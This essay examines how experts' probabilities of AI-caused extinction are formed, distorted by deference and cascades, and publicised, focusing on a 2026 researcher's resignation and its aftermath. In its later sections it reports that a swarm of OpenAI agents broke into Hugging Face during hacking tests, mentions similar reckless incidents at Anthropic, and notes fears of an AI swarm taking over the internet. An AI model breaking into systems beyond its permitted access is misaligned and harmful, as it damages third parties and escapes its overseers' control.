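The custom puts pressure on people who would rather say they don't know. When an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a probability in 2011, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Grace's 10% to 90% is the same sort of answer, as is the one Jan Leike, then a head of alignment at OpenAI, gave in 2023. His interviewer had guessed more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. He may have settled on it himself years earlier, but a reader who sees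 "Leike: 10–90%" in a list of expert estimates can't tell that the interviewer said it first.

Such wide ranges are still informative, because they exclude anyone who thinks the risk is negligible or nearly certain. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI safety, came close to making this a rule. In 2022, considering how likely a takeover would be if transformative AI were about to arrive, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident either way, meaning odds below 10% or above 90%. This is sensible advice about overconfidence, but many people in the field also had reason to want his good opinion.

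Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, set a higher minimum for a reasonable estimate. In 2023 he put doom at 70% and said that people who thought it was less than about 20% were being "very unreasonable". Even Yudkowsky takes care not to sound too sure. After Hinton attributed 99.999% confidence to him, *If Anyone Builds It* carried a correction calling that "an insane degree of confidence". Some people give numbers outside the respectable range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says at least 99.9%, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says less than 0.01%.

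Whether a number sounds extreme depends on who hears it. Roose considered his 10% optimistic, and Levin described her 20% as relatively low. At an accelerationist party, people would consider her a doomer for giving that number.

Qureshi's interview with Sun describes the opposite pressure, against sounding pessimistic about AI. Sun says accelerationists have turned "doomer" into almost a slur for pessimistic, passive people who, in their view, would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Startups now gain status by advertising how disruptive they are. Cluely's slogan was "Cheat on everything", and Mechanize says it wants to automate all human labour. Sun thinks the main effect is on careers, because talented young people are impressionable and may avoid a field their friends find uncool. She believes technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers like Hinton have raised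 the alarm.

A person at a party might raise their number to avoid seeming naive, or lower it to avoid seeming like a doomer. Both pressures are plausible, but the anecdotes don't show how much either has changed anyone's answer.

People's answers may depend more on who goes into AI than on manners. Roose told Sun that people at the labs often struggle to care about anything except AI. He was reluctant to say that the work had changed them, because many had grown up reading LessWrong and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and had gone into AI for that reason. He suggested that the field may select for people who see their work in grand terms.

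A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 computer science graduates are very worried about extinction, and that half of them go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 950. The field then has 25 very worried recruits and 19 others. About 57% of the recruits are very worried, compared with 5% of the graduating class, even though nobody changed their mind or misreported their views.

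People who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to join the field, so its high average is weaker evidence than it would be if its members had started out with ordinary views and changed their minds after studying the subject. The majority may still be right. People who believe a disease is dangerous are also more likely to become epidemiologists, and we still ask epidemiologists about it. People who did change their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did, are more informative, but the press also rarely covers professors who look into extinction and remain calm.

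### Hinton's two numbers

In an early interview, Geoffrey Hinton was asked for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He laughed and put it somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, then said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. The LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribes the exchange.

In June 2024 he was more forthcoming at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He arrived at 10% to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

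The rationalist and effective altruist communities call an estimate based on the arguments alone an "independent impression", and one that also gives weight to other people's opinions an "all-things-considered view". Hinton's "more than 50%" is the first kind and his 10–20% is the second, so the two figures are compatible.

Which figure people hear depends on who quotes him. Axios gives only the 10–20%, while *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the figure above 50%. Both quotations are accurate, but either one alone gives readers a mistaken idea of what Hinton believes or how he got there.

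Hinton's adjustment is surprisingly large. Suppose the people he knows average 10%, his own impression is exactly 50%, and his final view is 15%, the middle of his range. To get from 50 to 15, he must give his own reasoning one eighth of the weight and their views seven eighths, since 50 × 1/8 + 10 × 7/8 = 15. If Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, defers this much, a graduate student at one of Grace's dinners could easily defer more.

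### How agreement can grow without evidence

Five people who have studied the risk separately might privately estimate it at 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, an average of 17.2%. If each publishes the midpoint between their own estimate and that average, out of respect for the other four, the person at 50% publishes (50 + 17.2) ÷ 2 = 33.6%.

| Private estimate | Published estimate | After adjusting again |
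|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.6% | 25.4% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 13.2% |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has fallen from 49 points to 24.5, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the five then read each other's published figures and again move halfway to the average, the gap falls to about 12 points.

The average stays at 17.2% throughout, so someone who needs only the average loses nothing. But the middle estimate rises from 10% to 13.6% after one round, because the person at 50% pulls the average well above what most of the group believes. A reporter could now write that all five experts put the risk above 9%, even though two of them privately think it is 5% or less. The reporter could also write that none of them puts it as high as 50%, which would hide how worried one of them is.

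In this simple example, you could recover the private figures by doubling each published estimate and subtracting 17.2, which turns the 9.1% back into 1%. In real life, nobody says how much weight they gave to their friends' estimates, and most people probably don't know.

The damage gets worse when people answer in turn and can say only yes or no. Suppose a group is asked this way whether AI is an extinction risk. Each person has researched the question and reached a private verdict that has a 70% chance of being right. They hear the earlier answers but not the reasons. Anna concludes that the risk is real and says so. Ben has reached the same verdict by himself and agrees. Carla's research points the other way, but she counts two verdicts against one and goes along with them. Dev realises that Carla would have agreed whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her answer. Like Carla,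 he has only Anna's and Ben's verdicts to weigh alongside his own, so he goes along too, as does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others adopted it before them. A hundred people may end up agreeing based on research by two of them. If the risk is not real, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that Anna and Ben were both wrong and misled the other 98. A cascade can just as easily make people complacent. If Anna and Ben had laughed at the idea, Carla might have kept her worries to herself.

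Percentages preserve some of the doubt that a plain yes would hide. In the group of five, the most sceptical member still publishes the lowest number, whereas Carla's doubt disappears completely. This is a good reason to prefer "9%" to "I'm worried too". Percentages preserve less doubt when everyone keeps to the respectable range, because an answer of "between 10 and 90" conveys hardly more than a yes.

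People can still have good reason to consider each other's estimates. If five people make honest estimates and their mistakes are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average will usually be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Someone who has spent a weekend on AI risk would be foolish to trust their own conclusion as much as that of someone who has studied it for ten years. Deference makes sense when the other people know more than you do, reached their views separately, and have some record of being right.

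Each of those conditions is doubtful for p(doom). Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes correctly. It isn't obvious who knows more, since someone brilliant at training neural networks may have no special insight into whether governments will regulate them. And the estimates are often far from independent. Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, whose table of probabilities people still quote. They were a couple at the time, and two of their six housemates were among the early employees. They may have reasoned very carefully, but an outsider who sees both of their estimates shouldn't treat them as independent.

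Reliance on Hinton's figures could easily become circular. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends telling people what Hinton believes, as a reason to pay attention to the arguments. That is fair enough if they then read the arguments. But if they simply move their own number towards his 10–20%, they are deferring to a figure he reached by deferring to others, and he may later take their new numbers as further confirmation.

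The easiest remedy is to give both figures and label them, as Hinton did. The all-things-considered view is better for placing a bet or choosing a policy, because it uses everything the person knows. Independent impressions are more useful in a survey or a dinner-table discussion, because the group can average them without counting anyone's opinion twice. Some researchers already ask for them. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and not defer to other people.

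### Is the community talking to itself?

Critics outside the field think the problem goes well beyond a few polite adjustments. Shazeda Ahmed's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) describes AI safety as a tightly networked set of communities whose ideas might crowd out other points of view. She and her colleagues at Princeton began tracing the field's origins in spring 2022, and their full study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

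The paper defines an epistemic culture as the habits by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. It examines four sites of this work in AI safety: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions with pools of up to $1 million. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a tech company and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. At each stage, the student's new friends, employer and reading material come from the same network. Funding helped the network grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later went bankrupt.

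Ahmed concedes that a growing number of people enter AI safety with no ties to effective altruism, but says they still have to pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped. She also thinks the press makes things worse by treating a few companies and personalities as spokesmen for far more people than they represent.

The example of the imaginary student shows how someone could arrive at a p(doom) of 20% without ever meeting a thoughtful person who says 1%, but it doesn't show whether 20% is too high. A close-knit group with odd habits can still be right, and the people who dismissed AI risk for decades had a culture of their own. Ahmed also misjudges her subjects' timescale. She writes that the idea of safety behind the Bletchley summit concerns a future "hundreds of years from now", but many of the people with the highest numbers expect the danger within ten years.

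Few of the replies from inside the community dispute the basic description. When a LessWrong user shared the study's abstract and introduction, one reader complained that it was hard to read and didn't seem to state its main point. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander satirizes the problem the study describes in *SOTA On Bay Area House Party*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One partygoer admits that most of the world would hate everyone in the room, but says none of them mind because all the friends they talk to at parties agree that their ideas are good.

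The more serious defence is that closeness saves time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research. He said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said hiring a person he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Researchers who worried about extinction also worked almost alone for about a decade, so it is not surprising that they got to know each other.

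Transformer still finds the drawbacks worrying. The article says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Many of the training programmes for newcomers depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. This funding might have given the outlet a reason to go easy on the field, so its criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

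The AI researcher David Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence format for the 2023 extinction statement, has criticised the community from within. He asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is what Ahmed is afraid of, because agreement among people who talk only to their colleagues is very weak evidence that they are right.

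*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and her colleagues' description of a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes rules as a remedy. Instead of sharing work informally on forums, researchers would publish their materials, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break it, so that outsiders could check their claims. These rules could improve experiments but would do less for p(doom) estimates, because most of them aren't based on experiments.

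The problem may also shrink as more people arrive. In a 2023 comment on Ahmed's essay, SusanC predicted that newcomers would soon outnumber the old guard and change the community's character. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, did rise about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. But donors in the same circle pay for MATS, so its graduates may absorb the old guard's views along with their training.

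### An outsider makes up his mind

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how someone from outside the circles where AI risk was already discussed comes to form a view. Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Until recently he had preferred to worry about climate change. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and thought that a lot of people should be trying to find out.

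He admits that he had avoided the subject because of what he might have to do about it. He asks whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years. He notes that this estimate is not extreme in some circles. Years earlier he had refused to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he feared it would make him a vegetarian. Wanting to avoid such an obligation is a motive for a low p(doom) that has nothing to do with the evidence, and it must be common among people outside Berkeley's AI circles.

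Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to everyone at first, such as one he used to rely on, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Above it are the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. He hopes only that people who dismiss the risk for a bottom-layer reason will learn that their objection has been answered and that they need to respond to that answer. He doesn't ask readers to adopt any particular estimate. This is more useful than swapping percentages because it shows people where their arguments need work.

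Even Gowers's view isn't strictly independent. A fellow mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner. He finished it within 24 hours and organised much of his thinking around it, and he says that many people have probably had even his own ideas before. But he explains his reasoning, so readers can judge it directly without having to decide how far to trust him.

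In November 2024 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he wanted to record a long conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on the danger, and someone suggested Gowers. They recorded three hours in January 2025, but nobody released it. Gowers thinks this was probably because he didn't take the risk seriously enough and offered Yudkowsky little beyond bottom-layer arguments, though the sound also had problems. He may be right that experts would have learned nothing from it, but most listeners would have been at the bottom layer themselves and could have heard Yudkowsky answer their objections.

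## How did warnings from inside AI companies become national news?

When a researcher resigns from an AI company and says publicly that the risk of extinction is the reason, the warning reaches more people than it would in private conversation. Newspapers then have an event to report and a witness who has seen the work from the inside.

Geoffrey Hinton set the pattern in May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI and explained his decision to the New York Times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Hinton could rely only on his own powers of persuasion. ChatGPT was five months old, and there was no public grievance against the AI industry for him to draw on.

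In May 2024 Jan Leike, a head of alignment at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the same month. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw these departures as company drama, because OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman the previous November and then rehired him. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, also resigned in 2024. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he said OpenAI was not behaving responsibly in its pursuit of superintelligence.

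In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who speak out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Reporters could cover most of the 2024 complaints as stories about how one company treated its safety teams. Mrinank Sharma gave a broader warning when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril", but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

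| Who left | Company and date | Work | Views of the resignation post on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks | No comparable post |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Training new models | 169 million in five days |

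Coxon was the least known of the four, and his job was to make models more capable, not safer.

### Seven posts on a Tuesday evening

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* calls the announcement his first tweet.

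Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces nearly all of the thread. Coxon began by accusing his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself. In the third post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

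Coxon was more hopeful about remedies. He wrote that agreements among American labs to slow down had become more realistic, though preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon suggested a ban and urged lab researchers to call for different conditions, but he did not say what ordinary readers could do.

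Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly 83 minutes after Coxon's posts, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Some newspapers reported that he replied within minutes, and others that he replied the following day. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up he added that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

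Hubinger's reply confirms less of Coxon's claim than it seems to. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, whereas Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so a person could agree with all of Hubinger's post and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Hubinger was also giving a personal estimate, as Stanciuc (2026) reminded readers the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

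Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, also backed Coxon that evening. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted his remark that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks blamed commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

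Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly, and accounts differ on how long. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had been there for four months and left with no shares, because employees must stay six months before their shares vest. The political scientist Ian Bremmer taunted him for reaching such a definite conclusion after "six weeks on the job". *I Agree With Jacob*, by a software blogger (paddo, 2026), repeats both the four-month figure and a report that Coxon joined in July, but these can't both be right, because July to early September is ten weeks at most.

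Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He thought the race itself was irresponsible, even if the people running it were conscientious, whereas Leike had complained that his employer neglected safety work.

### From X to television

*Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* (Harding) reported that the first post had 86 million views by the morning of Wednesday 9 September. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported 104 million later that day. Forlini reported over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. The copy of the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), published on 15 September, also shows 169 million. So about half of the views came within a day, and almost all within a week.

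X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it, so one person can account for many views. The counts are still useful for comparing posts. When Zeteo copied them on 10 September, the post with the extinction sentence had 24.1 million views, and Hubinger's reply, which quoted that sentence, had 40.2 million. The claim about extinction was therefore viewed more often in Hubinger's reply than in Coxon's own post. Most people who saw the famous first post saw only an accusation that two companies were racing and gambling with their lives.

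Newspapers reversed that emphasis and put "kill us all" in their headlines. The press had also been involved from the start. According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He regards this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a source gives a newspaper a story early on condition that it waits to publish. But someone with no history of posting has few followers to spread a message, so the early help may have mattered a good deal.

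By Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN with Anderson Cooper, where he was more careful than in his thread. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told Cooper, because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight the same day and called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. Coxon was more alarming in print. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "crunch time" and the "endgame".

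Gizmodo mocked all this in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, but other outlets moved on from the resignation to the argument behind it. The Wall Street Journal published an explainer, which Mint reprinted as *How would AI actually kill us all?* The Los Angeles Times column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky wishing a happy Coxon Day "to all who will one day celebrate it". Yudkowsky had been making a bleaker version of the case for years, but Coxon drew more attention with a single thread.

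### The rest of September

Politicians responded within a day, often by promoting bills already in progress. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded people that he was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. His ally in the House, Greg Casar, called the situation an emergency and asked for hearings. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, urged support for the oversight bill she had introduced with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) lists all three responses. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

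On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

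His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He still wasn't asking for one, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

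Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would give up most of what Amodei wanted, because a company can lose control of a model it hasn't released. Musk also had a commercial reason to be polite. Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

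On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view, the two men agreed on almost nothing except the danger, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and objected to private companies making such decisions at all.

The essay came out four days after Coxon's thread, but the idea in it was older. Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Amodei had signed a staff letter on the subject in July. Altman said on a podcast late that month that "we may have to pace" AI development, and he wrote in September that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, more than what they proposed.

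In the week of 14 September Sanders appeared at the same conference as an unlikely ally, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, who shares his deep distrust of technology billionaires. Sanders's remarks, as quoted in The Irish Times, are mostly about lost jobs, lonely young people, schools, privacy and elections. He mentions only at the end that the industry's leaders say they are losing control. Bannon told the audience that the oligarchs "want you to be afraid". Coxon's warning had brought both men a larger audience, but neither was talking mainly about extinction.

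Trump rejected the warning outright. During a visit to Ireland he said that slowing down would help China. On 14 September he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*) and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who held his microphone to the phone so that a conference audience could hear them agree that there should be no slowdown. Vice-President Vance advised companies that thought they were building Frankenstein's monster to stop. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, called the Democrats' alarm an attempt to influence the midterm elections.

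Congress did not pass anything. On 16 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, sent members home a day early to campaign. News broke the next day that Altman and other technology executives would attend a White House state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do. That is a fair objection to how people often interpret p(doom), though Paul Christiano's estimates, for one, already allowed for efforts to reduce the risk.

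### Why did this warning travel so far?

One explanation is that speaking out cost Coxon money, which is a good reason to think he was sincere. Economists call a message a costly signal if sending it means giving up something that an insincere person would keep. Two more months at Anthropic would have given Coxon shares in a company that was preparing to sell stock to the public, with reports of a valuation as high as $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*.

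The shares don't explain why so many people viewed Coxon's thread, which mentions the resignation but not the shares. Coxon explained those to Axios on Wednesday, and the first post already had 86 million views that morning. Kokotajlo had also risked more. In 2024 he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He became well known among people who follow AI, but he drew far less attention than Coxon.

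Paddo argues that the warnings became national news because Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said, whereas earlier leavers had met with silence. That overstates the silence, since Altman publicly conceded in 2024 that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But Altman was admitting to unfinished work, while Hubinger was estimating the probability that everyone would die. Hubinger's reply also gave editors a stronger basis for a front-page story. Until then they had only one recent recruit's claim about what his colleagues believed, and now a senior colleague who still worked there had confirmed it under his own name.

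Hubinger's post got more views than the one it quoted, so his confirmation may have helped the thread spread. But the thread could also have been spreading already, which would have attracted more replies and more readers for each reply. Hourly view counts for the 83 minutes before he posted would help settle this. If the thread was already heading for tens of millions of views, his confirmation mattered more to newspaper coverage than to the thread's spread on X.

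The break-in at Hugging Face is a third possible explanation. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leike and Sharma had no such event to point to, but Coxon told WIRED that incidents like it had helped spur him to speak, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

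It is harder to say whether this moved the public. A break-in gives people something to picture, but it does not obviously lead to extinction. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security practice may be a more achievable first step. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed similar incidents of its own on badly run tests. In September, after finding another case, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness.

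*Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff letter asking for government help with pacing AI, provides a rough test of both explanations. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories were insiders, some of them very senior. Reporters covered the letter, but it caused no uproar comparable to Coxon's. Together, a recent incident and the agreement of insiders were evidently not enough to cause one. The letter's request was also careful and technical, and a phrase like "technical and governance tools" seems ill-suited to the evening news.

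The coming stock listings are the weakest explanation for how far the warnings spread. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The filing gave financial journalists a reason to care about anyone leaving, and led some people to suspect that the warnings were marketing. But the listings were just as close in August, without a comparable uproar, and Coxon had no shares in Anthropic to promote. On 12 September Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year, given everything happening with safety. This was a smaller sacrifice than it sounded, because his finance chief had told staff the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027.

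Lichtenberg thinks the public mood better explains the warnings' reach. He writes that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and that by September politicians in both parties were trying to restrict them. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and Coxon resigned after it had turned. People who already resented the industry for its electricity use may have been glad to hear an insider call it reckless. Noahpinion adds that AI had recently solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, but admits that it isn't clear why Coxon drew so much more attention than his predecessors.

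Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can start from something as small as which accounts share a post first. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

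Those two make the most useful comparison because they left the same company within seven months of each other, yet one post drew well over a hundred times as many views as the other. This rules out some simple explanations for the difference, such as a safety-conscious employer or the act of resigning. But nearly everything else differed between February and September, including the public mood, the break-in, the colleague's reply, the arranged newspaper story and the bluntness of the words. One success and three or four modest precedents are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

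### Do staff fear more in private than they say in public?

Coxon claims in his thread that executives and senior researchers among his colleagues "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. Readers can't check this. He could mean that they keep quiet, that they choose milder words for the same belief, or that they give the public a lower probability than the one they hold. Only the last would be a false statement about the risk.

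Good evidence would show how the same person answered the same question in both settings. Internal messages that came out in a lawsuit might do this. An anonymous survey of lab staff might also help if researchers could compare the answers with signed statements from people in similar jobs. Coxon's evidence is much weaker because it is one person's memory of what unnamed colleagues said.

Several people supported Coxon from their own experience. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that the fear was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. These reports from named people with reputations are useful, but people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than people who thought he was exaggerating about their friends.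 A colleague who disagreed would have had to contradict a popular thread in front of millions.

Zvi Mowshowitz and paddo both called the episode a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, unlike an information cascade, people reveal a view they already held once they see that others will admit to it. The Center for AI Safety had hoped its one-sentence statement in 2023 would have much the same effect. Showing that the episode was a preference cascade would require evidence that the people who replied had kept quiet before and had already been as worried as they now said they were.

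Staff letters give some reason to think that employees hide their views. The four signers of the June 2024 letter about retaliation who still worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names. In early 2026 over 450 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of AI, and about half stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. Neither letter was mainly about extinction, but they show that many employees will express a controversial view only if their names are kept from the public.

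*Pacing the Frontier* is evidence in the other direction. By early August its website listed 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). People that senior were willing to be publicly associated with slowing down. Readers can't tell from the letter whether they privately wanted something stronger, or why other employees didn't sign. Those employees may have disagreed, been afraid, or never got round to it.

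The large anonymous surveys of AI researchers don't settle the matter either, because they sample people who publish papers, most of whom don't work at frontier labs. But they do weaken the idea that the fear was a secret. Noahpinion argues that anyone who wanted to know could have learned years ago that many AI researchers think the technology might kill everyone. In 2023, the heads of the three leading labs had also signed a public statement that named extinction as a risk. Coxon was telling the public something new only if the fear inside the labs was stronger or more immediate than those statements suggested.

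Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so the company's leaders were unusually worried before they had any of its secrets. That is a simpler explanation for Marks's remark about seniority than the idea that senior people worry more because they know more. Coxon's description of OpenAI, where he thought many people had not grasped the stakes, also fits badly with the claim that people building AI are generally terrified.

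The clearest gap is between what companies and their employees say. When CBS asked Anthropic about the thread, the company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while its head of alignment science was saying on 40 million screens that it had no plan for superintelligence. Individual employees may not have a private estimate of how likely extinction is. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction and that he found the current pace "frankly terrifying".

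## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments say, and can the numbers be trusted?

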